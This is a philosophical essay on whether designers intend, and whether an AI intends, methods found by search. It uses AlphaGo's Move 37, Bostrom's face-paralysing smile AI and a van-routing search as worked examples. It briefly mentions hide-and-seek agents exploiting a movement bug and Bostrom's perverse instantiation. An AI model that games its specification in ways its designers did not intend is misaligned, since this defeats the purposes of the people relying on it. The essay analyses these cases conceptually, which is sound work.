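# Does an AI Act Unintentionally When It Uses a Method Its Designers Did Not Foresee?

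## The question and the terms it needs

People who build artificial intelligence (AI) systems often set a goal and let the system find a way to reach it. Sometimes it finds a way that nobody had thought of. People may then call the system ingenious or say that it did something "unintended", and the difference between these two judgments is not obvious.

In March 2016, AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that commentators thought was a mistake. This move, Move 37, turned out to decide the game, and it surprised and pleased AlphaGo's makers.

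In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines programmers who give a far more capable AI the goal of making people smile. The AI paralyses everyone's facial muscles into a fixed grin.

The designers did not foresee the method in either case, but usually only the grin counts as a failure. (Bostrom's programmers might have pictured an AI that tells jokes, according to a summary of the book from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies.) DeepMind plainly did not mind the surprise. After the match, its owner, Google, put the chance of a human playing Move 37 at 1 in 10,000 and welcomed the program's ability to find solutions that people "would not consider". DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis was more impressed by how AlphaGo won than by the win itself, according to Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo*. The philosopher Steve Petersen (2016) argues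 more generally in *Superintelligence as superethical* that part of AI's purpose is to devise means that elude us.

So novelty alone can't be what is wrong with the grin. A result is unanticipated if the person in question did not foresee it, and unintended if that person did not aim at it. A patient who agrees to an operation foresees the scar without aiming at it, so a result can be anticipated but unintended. Much of the dispute is about whether a result can also be intended but unanticipated.

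### Whose intention?

The word "unintended" does not specify whose intention is meant. It could mean that the designers did not intend the method, or that the system did not use it intentionally. Whether the designers intended it depends on what they were committed to when they set the system going, while whether the system used it intentionally depends on how it came to do what it did and on whether a machine can have intentions at all.

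An outcome can be unintended by the person who makes a request but intended by the one who carries it out. Wolf-Brenner's *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions* gives the example of someone who asks for a sandwich without mentioning being a vegetarian, and gets ham and cheese. The asker did not intend a ham sandwich, but the maker used ham intentionally. Wolf-Brenner thinks it would be wrong to blame the maker, who knew only part of what the asker wanted. The mismatch can also run the other way, as when a clockmaker intends a pendulum to swing but the pendulum has no intentions.

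Nobody doubts that the sandwich-maker has intentions, but whether an AI has them is part of the dispute. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) sets out to define intention for artificial agents, but concedes that no definition is universally accepted and that ascribing intent to these agents is contentious.

### Three guises of intention

An intention here means a commitment to do something or bring something about, which guides planning and action. A strong desire is not enough, since someone can badly want a second dessert and have no intention of eating one.

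The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes three ways in which intention appears. The first is intention for the future, as when a writer intends to finish an article by the end of the month. The second is intentional action, as when the writer types words intentionally. The third is the intention with which someone acts, as when the writer types with the further intention of producing an opening sentence. Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), one of the founding works of the modern subject, starts from the same three. Anscombe thought it implausible that the word simply has three senses, and philosophers have looked for what connects the three ever since.

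Philosophers have not agreed on how to explain intention. In 1963, Donald Davidson tried to explain it without a separate state of intending. On his account, to give the intention with which someone acts is to redescribe the action in terms of a reason, which consists of a favourable attitude to actions of a certain kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. But a person can intend to write a book review before opening the book, when there is no action yet to redescribe, and Davidson later accepted this difficulty. Most philosophers now treat intention as a mental state and use it to explain both intentional action and the intention with which someone acts, though some followers of Anscombe still resist this approach.

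The guises matter for AI because designers form most of their intentions in advance. *Where does AlphaGo go now?* (Hurley, 2025) describes how Aja Huang, one of the researchers who started the project, sat at the board and placed AlphaGo's stones. For Move 37, he put a black stone on the fifth line. This was an intentional action, done with the further intention of carrying out the program's choice. While building AlphaGo, however, neither Huang nor anyone else on the team had intended it to play there. Whether the designers intended Move 37 therefore depends on the guise, and the difficult question is about their intentions beforehand.

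### Intentional under a description

Huang's move also shows why "was it intentional?" can be a badly formed question. Huang intentionally placed a stone on a particular point. In doing so, Huang also placed the stone that would decide the game, but could not have known that at the time.

Anscombe defines intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. The question does not apply if the agent answers "I did not know I was doing that". But one action has many descriptions, and the agent may know of it under only some of them, so it can be intentional under one description and not under another.

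In Davidson's example, a person comes home and flips a switch, which turns on the light, illuminates the room and alerts a burglar. On the view that Davidson shared with Anscombe, this is one act with four descriptions. The act is intentional under the first three descriptions but unintentional under the fourth, alerting the burglar, because the person did not know a burglar was there.

Not everyone counts acts this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* (2002) also considers a chain of actions, each causing the next. On that count the alerting would be a further act, but still an unintentional one, so the choice makes little difference here. A more awkward problem is that the phrase "under a description," though useful, doesn't settle what falls "under" a description. Suppose someone intentionally causes himself to trip. That description is true only if he trips, but the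 tripping itself is an involuntary stumble and presumably not intentional under any description.

It gives the same result when applied to the designers in both opening cases. DeepMind's team intentionally built a program that would find winning moves, but did not know they were building one that would play Move 37. Bostrom's programmers intentionally build a system that will make people smile, but do not know they are building one that will freeze faces. In each case the designers recognise one description and would be surprised by the other. The existence of an unknown description therefore cannot fully explain why the grin is a failure and Move 37 a triumph.

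### Ends, means and side effects

An end is what someone aims at, a means is what they do to reach it, and a side effect is a result that no one aims at. In *Intention, Intentional Action and Moral Considerations*, Knobe counts an outcome as a foreseen side effect when the agent knows that the behaviour will cause it but does not behave that way in order to cause it.

In Anscombe's best-known case, a man moves his arm to pump water, pumps water to refill a house's supply, and refills the supply to poison the people inside. Each step is the intention with which he takes the one before it. Poisoning the people is his end. Pumping and refilling are means, which he also aims at, though not for their own sake. If the pump handle squeaks, the squeak is a side effect.

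In a second version of the case, the man knows that the water is poisonous but says that he does not care about that and is only doing his job. His arm moves exactly as before and the same people die, but the poisoning plays a different role in his reasons. Anscombe's way of telling the two cases apart is that someone who does one thing in order that another should happen cannot accept "but if you do that, it won't happen" and keep the same intention. If the poisoner learns that the water is harmless, he has no reason to go on pumping, while the man who is only doing his job carries on.

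The same check applies to the imagined AI. If paralysis did not produce smiles, the AI would have no use for it, so paralysis is a means. Move 37 was likewise a means to winning. The terror of the people with frozen faces is a side effect, because the AI would get its smiles just as well without it. Complaints about AI often confuse side effects with means. A side effect can also be welcome. *Intention, Foresight and Responsibility*, a chapter on intention in criminal law, allows that an agent might want a foreseen side effect, as long as she does not act in order to bring it about.

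Philosophers disagree about whether people bring about foreseen side effects intentionally. In the standard test case, from Gilbert Harman, a sniper fires in order to kill a soldier, knowing that the shot will alert the enemy. Alerting the enemy is neither the sniper's goal nor a means to it.

Alfred Mele and Paul Moser, quoted in Shepherd's *The Shape of Agency* (2021), argue that the sniper alerts the enemy neither intentionally nor unintentionally. The sniper does not do it unknowingly, inadvertently or by accident, so it is not unintentional. But on their account an intentional act requires aiming at the result, and the sniper is not aiming to alert the enemy. They call such an act "nonintentional". The person at the light switch, by contrast, alerted the burglar unintentionally, because they did so unknowingly.

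*Intentional, Unintentional, or Neither?* (2012) lists several defenders of the category, but the matter remains unsettled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention, citing Harman and Michael Bratman, holds that people sometimes do intentionally what they merely foresee. It concludes that, on this view, the man who pumps for his wages poisons the household intentionally, even though he does not intend to. Shepherd agrees with Mele and Moser that the sniper does not alert the enemy intentionally, but would be just as happy to say that the sniper knowingly caused it, without using the extra label. That may be enough for assigning blame, since people can deserve blame for what they knowingly cause. The label is still useful for AI, because "unintended" covers both effects that designers foresaw and effects they did not. A team that trains a system expecting it to exploit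 a particular bug, but wishing it wouldn't, is in the sniper's position, while a team unaware of the bug is in the position of the person at the switch.

### What the designers supply and what the search supplies

Wolf-Brenner uses the example of a digital mouse in a maze to explain how designers can be unaware of a method their own system uses. The designers set an objective, which is to eat as much food as possible and step in as few traps as possible. They fix the actions available to the mouse, such as turning, moving, waiting, gnawing and jumping. They also build the environment, which is the maze with its food and traps. Together these make up the specification, which is what designers actually give a system, as opposed to what they want from it.

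The designers run the mouse through many mazes rather than writing down a route, and a training process adjusts its behaviour towards whatever earns more reward. This is called reinforcement learning. It produces a policy, which is a rule the system uses to choose an action in each situation. Search is the wider term for any process that generates candidate methods and compares them, whether during training or while the system is in use.

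AlphaGo both learned from past games and looked ahead during play. Its lead researcher, David Silver, told Hurley that in training, a win reinforced the kinds of things the program had done in that game and a loss made them less likely. During a match, it looked ahead along the most promising lines of play and picked the move most likely to win, according to Hassabis (2026) in *From games to biology and beyond*. DeepMind supplied the aim of winning and the rules of the game, neither of which specified placing a stone on the fifth line at move 37.

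Designers can know every action a system is permitted to take without knowing every method it could use. Wolf-Brenner imagines a mouse with three actions that it can chain up to ten times, and puts the number of possibilities at well over 500. That estimate is far too low if order matters, because there are 88,572 different sequences of one to ten steps. Nobody reads through that many in advance, and Go has vastly more.

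Designers sometimes supply part of the method as well as the goal. Strong players supplied much of the method for traditional game engines by writing thousands of rules by hand. The AlphaGo that beat Lee began by learning from the games of human experts, so its makers gave it examples of method along with a goal. Designers can also leave the objective incomplete, and a training process can only work with the version they wrote down. For example, "Make us smile" does not specify what counts as a smile, whether more smiles are better than longer ones, or who "us" is.

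### Five views

Three views concern the designers' intentions. The first is that nobody can intend a method while still searching for it, because they would already have to know what the search will find. Wolf-Brenner raises this difficulty. The second is that designers who intend a goal, and who set a system to find a way to reach it, also intend whatever method it finds. The third takes "unintended" to mean contrary to what the designers meant. Bostrom's term "perverse instantiation" relies on this meaning. It covers cases like the grin, in which a system satisfies the criteria of its final goal in a way that violates its programmers' intentions.

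The other two views are about the AI system, and either is compatible with any view about the designers. One is that the AI intends the method it selects, because it selects that method as a means to its goal. The other is that AI systems have no intentions, so they don't use any method intentionally, whether or not their designers foresaw it.

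## The view that a method still being searched for cannot be intended

Wolf-Brenner came to this view by criticizing Bostrom's term "perverse instantiation". A perverse instantiation violates the programmers' intentions, which Wolf-Brenner takes to cover the method as well as the goal. This raises the question of which method the programmers intended.

Designers use reinforcement learning because they want a good method and don't have one. They give the system little or no instruction about how to reach the goal, and they intend it to be free to experiment within limits. Wolf-Brenner argues that they could intend the method it finds only if they already knew what the search would turn up, so searching for a solution while already intending it "seems contradictory". It follows that designers do not intend the methods their systems discover. If a perverse instantiation is simply a goal reached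 by an unintended method, then most of what this kind of AI achieves is perverse, and Move 37 is a perverse instantiation just as the frozen grin is.

Wolf-Brenner does not accept that result, and concludes that the term needs a better definition. In Wolf-Brenner's view, the programmers intended Move 37 insofar as it served the goal of winning by the rules, but arguably did not intend the move itself. Wolf-Brenner writes in the paper's conclusion that it appears contradictory to claim to have intended a particular method that an AI has only just discovered, but also that not every method designers were unaware of is unintended. These two remarks are hard to reconcile, and Wolf-Brenner does not reconcile them, but suggests that people may be conflating "unintended" with "unanticipated".

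These points are about the designers. They do not settle whether AlphaGo played Move 37 intentionally, because the program had already finished its search for that turn when it selected the move.

### Not having thought of a method, and not having settled on one

Wolf-Brenner also gives a simpler reason why designers do not intend what a search finds: they never thought of it. The digital mouse's 88,572 possible sequences of actions (3 + 3² + 3³ + … + 3¹⁰) are supposed to illustrate this.

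A person could think of every method open to the mouse without intending the winning one, so the argument does not need the number to be too large for anyone to have in mind. A computer could print the whole list in moments, and at ten seconds a line one person could read it in about six working weeks. That reader would still not know which sequence collects the most food in a given maze, and would not intend the winning sequence any more than the other 88,571.

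The same is true of a single move in Go. The board has 361 points, and anyone on DeepMind's team could have pointed to the one where AlphaGo played Move 37. They could conceive of the move, but before that game they had no reason to choose it.

In other cases designers do seem never to have thought of the method, so they could neither accept nor reject it. Wolf-Brenner mentions an experiment in which AI agents played hide-and-seek, and the seekers learned to "surf" on crates to get over the hiders' shelters, exploiting how the programmers had implemented movement. But the view also has to cover Move 37, so it must rest on the fact that the designers had not settled on a method, whether or not they could have imagined it.

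### What speaks for the view

In 1936, the sociologist Robert Merton wrote about the "unanticipated consequences" of purposive action. Social scientists now mostly write "unintended consequences" instead, and Merton later used the two phrases as synonyms. The social scientist Frank de Zwart objects that this hides an important class of results, the ones that people foresee and accept without aiming at them, like the scar from an operation. De Zwart crosses the two distinctions in a table, which looks like this with medical examples filled in:

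| | Intended | Unintended |
|---|---|---|
| **Anticipated** | The drug relieves the pain | The drug has a known side effect |
| **Unanticipated** | (empty) | The drug has a side effect nobody knew of |

De Zwart leaves one cell of his table empty because he holds that anything intended must be anticipated. He treats this as obvious and concentrates on the top right cell. But if he is correct, designers who are surprised by a method did not intend it, and Wolf-Brenner's difficulty follows directly.

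Many philosophers would support him. On a widespread view described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who intends to do something believes that they will do it. Paul Grice noticed that it is odd to say you intend to do something but might not do it, and this is easy to explain if intending involves believing. Other philosophers explain it differently. An archer can surely intend to hit a distant target while expecting to miss. But DeepMind's team did not have Move 37 in mind in the way the archer has the target in mind.

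Work in the philosophy of thinking also supports this view, because trying to come up with an idea is a mental search. Mele argues that, strictly speaking, nobody can try to think of seven animals whose names begin with "g". One can only try to bring it about that one thinks of seven, for instance by concentrating on the task and silently keeping count.

Boyle (2010), reviewing *Mental Actions*, the collection in which Mele's essay appeared, explains why thought might differ from bodily action. Someone who raises an arm can have the movement in mind before making it, but someone who has in mind the thought they are aiming at seems to have already had that thought. A person who already has "goat" in mind has finished that part of the search, and it is hard to see how a person who doesn't could be aiming at "goat". Boyle presents this as a quick way of raising a difficulty and expects some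 readers to deny that there is one.

Galen Strawson's position is more extreme. Seli (2017) reports in *Strawson's Case for Mental Passivity* that Strawson thinks people act very little when they think. They can set their minds to a problem and keep their attention on it, but then they wait for the answer to come through processes that run largely by themselves once started. In his view, reaching the answer is not an action because the thinker does not control the outcome. Designers who start a training run and wait for a policy would be in much the same position.

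Seli replies that Strawson requires too much control. If an event counts as an action only when the agent controls it without doing anything else first, then even the mental efforts that Strawson accepts as actions would not count. Seli gives the example of someone who sets out to decide what to have for dinner and then thinks "I'll have pasta". The thought matches what the person set out to do, even though they did not have pasta in mind at the start.

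This also applies only partly to designers. Strawson's thesis is about which events are actions, and people intend many things that are not actions, such as that a room be lit. Boyle's difficulty arises because, in thought, having the result in mind is already reaching it. But someone can picture a black stone on the fifth line without playing it. A designer can therefore think of a method before anyone uses it and intend its use in the ordinary way. The designer still can't aim to come up with that particular method without having already come up with it.

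Plato raised a similar problem in the *Meno*, where Socrates restates an argument that nobody can search for what they know, since they have no need to, or for what they do not know, since they do not know what to look for. Carpenter and Ganeri (2009), in *Can You Seek The Answer To This Question?*, found the same dilemma in Indian philosophy, where Śabara posed it around 400 CE about moral duty. The Sanskrit word for inquiry literally means a desire to know, so the Indian version of the problem is how anyone can direct a desire at something unknown. Replacing "desire" with "intention" gives very nearly Wolf-Brenner's question.

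Carpenter and Ganeri point out that Socrates' version uses "know" in two senses. A search is needless only for someone who knows everything about the thing, and impossible only for someone who has no idea what sort of thing it is. Most people who search have a partial description of what they are looking for.

The sceptic Śrīharṣa, writing around 1100, did not think partial descriptions would help. He held that an answer must describe its subject exactly as the question did, so someone who asks what proof there is of God's existence should accept the reply "a proof". He has an opponent object that the question was about some particular proof. Carpenter and Ganeri side with the opponent, though they allow that a question and its answer may need to share more than a subject. The questioner wanted the answer to give a particular proof, but did not want any one proof rather than another.

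### General and specific intention

The logician W. V. Quine found the same ambiguity in sentences about wanting and hunting. In *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes* (1956), he considers "I want a sloop", a sloop being a kind of sailing boat. The speaker may have their eye on a certain sloop. Or the speaker may want, in Quine's phrase, "mere relief from slooplessness", in which case any sloop will do. Using ∃x for "there is some x such that" and ∧ for "and", the two wishes are:

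- General: I wish that ∃x (x is a sloop ∧ I have x).
- Specific: ∃x (x is a sloop ∧ I wish that I have x).

Cohen (2008), in the lecture notes *Quine*, explains the difference by the position of "there is some". In the general wish, the phrase is part of what the speaker wishes for. In the specific wish, it comes outside the wish, so the sentence is true only if there is a particular boat that the speaker wishes to have. Quine called the two senses notional and relational. Philosophers also call them *de dicto* and *de re*, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano has used the term *de dicto* to explain what it means for an AI to try to do what someone wants.

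Replacing the boat with a method and the wisher with a designer, D, gives two intentions:

- General: D intends that ∃m (m is the best method ∧ the system uses m).
- Specific: ∃m (m is the best method ∧ D intends that the system uses m).

A designer who starts a search has the first intention but usually not the second. This is no more contradictory than wanting a boat before visiting the boatyard.

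D can intend that the system use the best method without intending that it use a particular method, M, even if M turns out to be the best. An example of Quine's about belief shows why. Ralph has several times glimpsed a man in a brown hat behaving suspiciously, and believes that he is a spy. Ralph also knows of a grey-haired pillar of the community, whom he remembers seeing once at the beach, and does not believe that this man is a spy. Ralph doesn't know that they are the same man. So replacing one description of a person with another after "Ralph believes that" can turn a truth into a falsehood. Quine says the same of striving and wishing, and intending seems no different.

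It is a fact about the world that M is the best method, and D may not know it. To get from the general intention to the specific one, D has to come to believe that M is the best method and then act on that belief.

Quine's own paper allows a step that threatens this reply. The step, which he called exportation, goes from believing that the man at the beach is not a spy to believing, of that man, that he is not a spy. If exportation also worked for intentions, and D intended that the system use the best method, then D would intend, of the best method, that the system use it. Since M is the best method, D would specifically intend M. DeepMind's team would then have had an intention about Move 37 that none of them could have recognised.

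The step is too permissive. Suppose Ralph believes that there are spies and that no two of them are the same height. He will then believe that the shortest spy is a spy, but it would be absurd to conclude that there is a particular person whom Ralph suspects. Philosophers have used this example to argue that exportation requires some further connection between the thinker and the thing thought about. In a search, that connection is missing until the search produces a result.

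Antonia Peacocke, in *How to Think Several Thoughts at Once*, applies the distinction to thinking, which also helps with Mele's and Strawson's cases. Someone who intentionally adds 25 and 34 intends to judge, of some number, that it is the sum. They do not start with 59 in mind, or they would have nothing to work out. Similarly, someone deciding where to go for lunch must end up with a specific restaurant but does not start with one in mind. In both cases, Peacocke says, the result is more determinate than the intention. This is normal for intentional thinking. It would be strange to call 59 an unintended answer, and just as strange to say that the person had intended, before doing the sum, to arrive at 59.

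### One search at three times

Suppose a delivery company wants the quickest round for a van with twelve stops. The stops can come in 479,001,600 different orders, so on Monday the company's planners set a program to search for the quickest. Their plan is partial, since it fixes the end and leaves the means for later. They intend that the van take the quickest round, whichever it is. If the driver asks on Monday whether the hospital will come first, the planners can only say that nobody knows yet. They do not intend any specific order of stops.

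On Monday night the program returns M, which starts at the farthest stop and crosses the river twice. The planners are asleep, and their intentions have not changed. Their general intention fits M, as it did on Monday morning, and they still have no specific intention about M. If the company has connected the program directly to a driverless van, the van can set off on M at dawn and do what the planners generally intended before any of them has heard of M.

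On Tuesday morning, before the van leaves the depot, the planners inspect M. They now know of it but have not yet decided to use it. They may notice that it passes a school at closing time and reject it. Michael Bratman's account of intention, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains why they have this choice. It is irrational to intend an end, believe that a certain means is necessary for it, and not intend the means. But a person can resolve this either by intending the means or by giving up the end. The planners can decide that they no longer want the quickest round if it involves passing the school at that time.

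If they send the van out on M instead, they then have a specific intention. It comes from their earlier intention to use the quickest round and their new belief that M is the quickest.

So adopting M later makes it an intended method from then on, but neither the adoption nor the planners' pleasure on Tuesday changes what they intended on Monday. Similarly, DeepMind's delight at Move 37 after the match does not show that anyone had intended it beforehand. Merton warned in 1936 that when people claim afterwards that they intended a result, it is hard to tell truth from rationalisation.

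Even when the planners adopt M, they intend it only under the descriptions they know. If M crosses a private yard that they overlooked on the map, they intentionally send the van along M but unintentionally send it through the yard. A planner who approves the program's output without reading it intends only to use this round, whatever it involves.

Designers' specific intentions are also limited when they adopt a policy rather than a single plan. A van's round is a finished list that planners can read in full before agreeing to it, whereas a policy goes on choosing actions in situations its designers never considered. DeepMind inspected and tested AlphaGo before entering it in the match, so the team specifically intended to use that program, but they did not thereby specifically intend each move it would make. Huang, who placed the stone for Move 37, formed a specific intention about that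 point on the board only when the move appeared on the screen.

### When the search returns the wrong method

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who intends to walk home by the shortest route but takes a wrong turn. The walker goes down the wrong street on purpose, believing that it is part of the shortest route. The walker therefore carries out the specific intention to go down that street but not the general intention to take the shortest way home.

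A search can produce the same split. Suppose the program misses M and returns N, which takes nine minutes longer. The planners believe that N is the quickest round and send the van on it. They specifically intend N, and the van follows it as they wish. But they also intend the van to take the quickest round, and it doesn't. They have both intentions, so saying only that they intend N, or that they do not, would leave something out.

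Because the program is connected directly to the van, the van can set off on N before anyone has looked at it. In that case the planners have no specific intention about N, and N does not fit their general intention either. N is therefore a better candidate for an unintended method than M, even though M would have surprised them just as much.

Much depends on how demanding the general intention was. Practical searches often stop at a good answer without proof that it is the best. If the planners intended only that the van take the quickest round the program could find overnight, then N fits. If they intended something quicker than last year's round, N may fit along with millions of others. AlphaGo's designers wanted it to win, which did not require each move to be the best possible. Wolf-Brenner writes of searching for "the optimal way" of satisfying a goal, which is stricter than most designers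 need.

### What is left of the contradiction

De Zwart's empty cell now looks less troubling. On Monday the planners both intend and anticipate that the van will take the quickest round. They neither anticipate nor specifically intend that it will take M. Each description belongs in a cell that de Zwart had already filled. Something seems to belong in the empty cell only if one changes the description between the two questions, asking whether the planners intended "the quickest round" but whether they anticipated "M".

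However, the planners might doubt that the program will find the quickest round and still intend that the van take it, just as the archer expects to miss but still intends to hit. If anticipating a result means expecting it, the success would be both intended and unanticipated under the same description. Philosophers who think that intending something involves believing it will happen would deny that the planners intend this. The table is easier to defend if "anticipated" means only that the planners had the result in mind.

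Someone can intend to use the best method, whatever it turns out to be, while still searching for it, and searching is the usual way to carry out that intention. But designers cannot intend a specific method if they have no way to distinguish it from the others.

Even a specific intention does not strictly exclude a search. Someone can intend to drive home by the motorway and still check for a faster road, ready to change their mind. A planner who has settled on M for good may still run the program to satisfy a manager. The planner's search is pointless as a way of deciding what to do, as Socrates complained of looking for what one already knows, but it involves no contradiction.

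The distinction between specific and general intentions also reconciles Wolf-Brenner's two closing remarks. Wolf-Brenner doubts that designers can have intended "a particular way" of reaching a goal when their AI has only just discovered that way. This doubt is sound if it concerns a specific intention. Wolf-Brenner also remarks that a method can be new to its designers without being unintended, which is correct if a general intention is enough.

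## The view that intending the goal includes whatever method is found

If designers can intend to use the best method before they know what it is, one might argue that they also intend whatever method the system finds. They wanted the goal, knew that reaching it would require some method, and set up a system to find one.

Much of the case for this view comes from Aquinas's thirteenth-century *Summa Theologiae*. Aquinas holds that to intend health is to will to have it by means of something else, not just to find it attractive. Someone who wants to take medicine for the sake of health wills both in one movement, because health is the reason for wanting the medicine. Aquinas compares this to seeing colour and light in a single act.

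Aquinas also allows one intention to cover several things. Wealth includes wine and clothing, so a person who intends to acquire wealth can intend to acquire those as well. A designer might similarly say that winning at Go includes the moves that win. But Aquinas says only that such a person can intend to acquire wine, not that they must, and someone who doesn't drink can intend to get rich without intending to acquire any.

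Aquinas also separates intention, which concerns the end, from choice, which concerns the means. His evidence is that people can intend an end before they have determined the means. A patient can intend to get well before any doctor has named a medicine, but has no medicine to choose until then. An inquiry into means, which Aquinas describes in *Question 14. Counsel, which precedes choice*, comes between intention and choice. It works backwards from the end until it reaches something the person can do at once. It takes the end for granted, since anyone who still doubts the end is not yet treating it as one. So for Aquinas, people can search for a means to something they already intend, but they choose the means only after the inquiry.

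### Kant and the indispensable means

Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), ties means to ends more tightly. So far as reason governs their actions, people who will an end also will the means to it that are indispensably necessary and in their power. Richard Lee, in *Kant on the Hypothetical Imperative*, writes this out as a set of conditions, which come to the following for an agent A whose actions reason governs. For every end E and every means M:

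(A wills E ∧ M is indispensably necessary to E ∧ M is in A's power) → A wills M

If either of two methods would achieve the end, neither is indispensable, so the principle does not imply that A wills either one. It covers only what all the workable methods have in common. The planners who want their van to make twelve deliveries must will that it leave the depot, because every round starts there. But many orders of stops would work, so the principle does not cover any particular order.

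Kant's principle does seem to pick out one method if the planners' end is the quickest round and only one round is quickest. M is then indispensable, and the principle appears to imply that the planners' will includes M on Monday, before the program has found it.

In *Willing the End Means Willing the Means*, Wooram Lee (2018) avoids this by reading Kant's principle as a description of what it is to will an end, which is to will that one do whatever is necessary for it. Most commentators instead take Kant to mean that a rational person *ought* to will the necessary means. On Wooram Lee's reading, people can will an end without knowing what is necessary for it, and they will a particular means only once they know that it is necessary. Someone who knows that M is the only way and still does not will M does not count as willing the end. The planners do not have this knowledge on Monday, so Kant's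 principle gives them only a general intention at that point.

### Plans with gaps

Michael Bratman's planning theory explains how people can be committed to an end before they have worked out the means. People have limited time to think, and they need to coordinate with each other and with their own later selves, so they settle part of a plan early and leave the rest for later. Bratman holds that planners must fill in the gaps as time goes by, or their plans become incoherent. They must also keep their plans consistent with each other and with their beliefs, which limits the options they go on to consider.

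Suppose someone intends to be at a wedding in Lisbon on Saturday and believes that the flights will sell out on Wednesday. They don't need to choose a flight on Monday, but if by Wednesday evening they still intend to go and have no intention of booking one, their planning has gone wrong. If they also intend to teach a class on Friday afternoon, they won't seriously consider the flight that leaves at two that day, even though their plan never explicitly ruled it out. *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, a review of Bratman's essays published by Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, makes the same point about the smaller plans that fill the gaps: the planner must be able to carry them all out together.

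Suppose a team plans to train a system, enter it in a match and let it choose the moves. The team must still fill many gaps in this plan, such as which games to train the system on, how much computing power to buy and who will place the stones. It does not have to decide the moves, because letting the system choose them is the means it has settled on. Once the system is running, the plan is coherent even if nobody has any intention about move 37, and Huang needed one only because somebody had to place the stone.

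A defender of the view could reply that the system fills the gap in the team's plan, and that the completed plan is still the team's. This is hard to accept if it means that the team intended each detail all along. The delivery planners cannot have intended every round the program might return, because they know the van cannot drive 479,001,600 rounds in a morning, and Bratman's consistency demand rules out such a set of intentions. So the defender has to say that the planners intended only the round the program returned.

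But suppose that two rounds, M and P, are equally quick, and the program returns whichever it happens to reach first. What the planners intended on Monday would then depend on which round the program happened to reach on Monday night, even though they would have thought and done the same things that day either way. Intentions guide planning, and an intention about M could not have guided anything on Monday.

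People can commit to something before its details are settled. A householder who agrees to pay whatever the plumber charges owes the full bill, even if it is twice what they guessed. But if the bill is £900, they did not intend to pay £900 when they agreed. Designers may likewise have to answer for a method they knew nothing about, without having intended it.

### Doing something intentionally without intending to do it

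The view has a more modest form, which drops the claim that designers intend the method and holds only that they bring it about intentionally. Whether this is possible depends on how intentional action is related to intention. Mele, Nadelhoffer and Khoudary (2021), in *Folk psychology and proximal intentions*, set out two rival answers:

- **The Simple View:** someone does A intentionally only if they have an intention to do A.
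- **The Single Phenomenon View:** someone who does A intentionally must have some relevant intention, but it need not be an intention to do A.

Bratman's best-known argument against the Simple View concerns someone who plays two video games at once. She tries to hit a target in each, knowing that the games are linked so that she cannot hit both. If she hits the first target, she hits it intentionally, so on the Simple View she intended to hit it. But she was trying just as hard to hit the second, so she must have intended that too. She then had two intentions that she knew could not both succeed, which seems irrational, although playing this way is not. Bratman concludes that she intended only to try for each target.

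The philosopher Hugh McCann objects that Bratman's account includes too many states that resemble intentions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one alternative is to keep the Simple View and say that people can sometimes have good reason to hold inconsistent intentions.

Alfred Mele's example of Alice is closer to the designers' situation. Alice takes many steps while mowing her lawn. Mele thinks it would be a mistake to deny that her next routine step is intentional, but sees no need to suppose that she specifically intends to take it. She is good at mowing and nothing is in her way, so her intention to mow can be enough. If Mele is right, the Simple View is false, and someone can use a means intentionally without intending that particular means.

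Santiago Amaya, whom Shepherd quotes in reply, thinks such steps are better described as nonintentional. People are often indifferent to the small things they do on the way to a goal, even when those things help. Amaya's test is whether leaving out a step would be a mistake in carrying out the intention. If Alice skips a step and still mows the lawn as she meant to, she has made no mistake. Shepherd sides with Mele but allows that the answer depends on how closely behaviour has to match a plan.

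By Amaya's test, Move 37 was nonintentional on the designers' part. If AlphaGo had won with a different move, DeepMind's team would not have failed at anything they set out to do. Mele's side of the argument does not obviously help the designers either, because Alice's steps are routine. Aquinas described similar actions that people do not deliberate about, either because the rules of a craft already prescribe how to do them, as when writers form letters, or because the details hardly affect the result. Move 37 belongs in neither group, since no rule of the craft prescribed it and it decided the game.

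The Single Phenomenon View also gives only a necessary condition. It requires some relevant intention but doesn't say that having one is enough. Bostrom's programmers had a relevant intention too, since they intended to make people smile. (If AlphaGo itself can have intentions, the Single Phenomenon View would allow it to play Move 37 intentionally with only an intention to win, but that would not make the move intentional on the team's part.)

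Mele and colleagues tested how closely ordinary speakers connect the two ideas. They gave 197 people in the United States stories about everyday actions and asked them to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). In one story, Carlos is in a neuroscience experiment where he can press either of two buttons, whichever he feels like. He presses the orange one and produces "a brain wave of type Q", though he knows nothing special about brain waves.

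| Statement about Carlos | "Intended" | "Intentionally" |
|---|---|---|
| He pressed the orange button | 6.27 | 6.28 |
| He produced that brain wave | 2.08 | 2.18 |

In all eight stories the paper discusses, the majority gave matching answers about "intended" and "intentionally". Mele and colleagues, who already reject the Simple View on other grounds, use the results against philosophers who think that people can act intentionally with no relevant intention. The results also make the modest form of the view sound less natural, because it needs one word to apply where the other doesn't. But the stories are about simple actions that take little or no thought, so they are weak evidence about a team that trains a system for months. Carlos's instructions left the choice of button open, as designers leave the method open, but Carlos made the choice himself, while designers leave it to the system.

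### Vague plans and delegated ones

The philosopher Kirk Ludwig suggests that an intention needs at least a vague plan. In his example, someone who wants to make a million on the stock market but has no idea how seems to have a wish rather than an intention. This fits Aquinas's remark that to intend health is to will to have it by means of something else.

Designers usually pass this test, because training a system and letting it search is a plan, and a more definite one than many people have when they attempt something difficult. Someone who wants to become a millionaire and hires a broker with a good record also has a plan, while someone who merely hopes to meet a broker someday probably does not. But the test only settles whether someone intends the *goal*. The investor who hires the broker may intend to become rich without intending to buy shares in a particular tin mine.

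Delegation raises a further difficulty, because Alice takes her own steps while designers leave the steps to something else. Aquinas did not think this always matters. He held that an architect directs others by command towards what the architect intends, and that a master can deliberate about what he will do through a servant, because the person who acts and the instrument are in a way a single cause. Treating them as a single cause is plausible when the servant carries out a method the master has chosen. It is much less plausible when the master asks only for a result and the servant works out how to get it, as when someone asks for a sandwich and is given ham.

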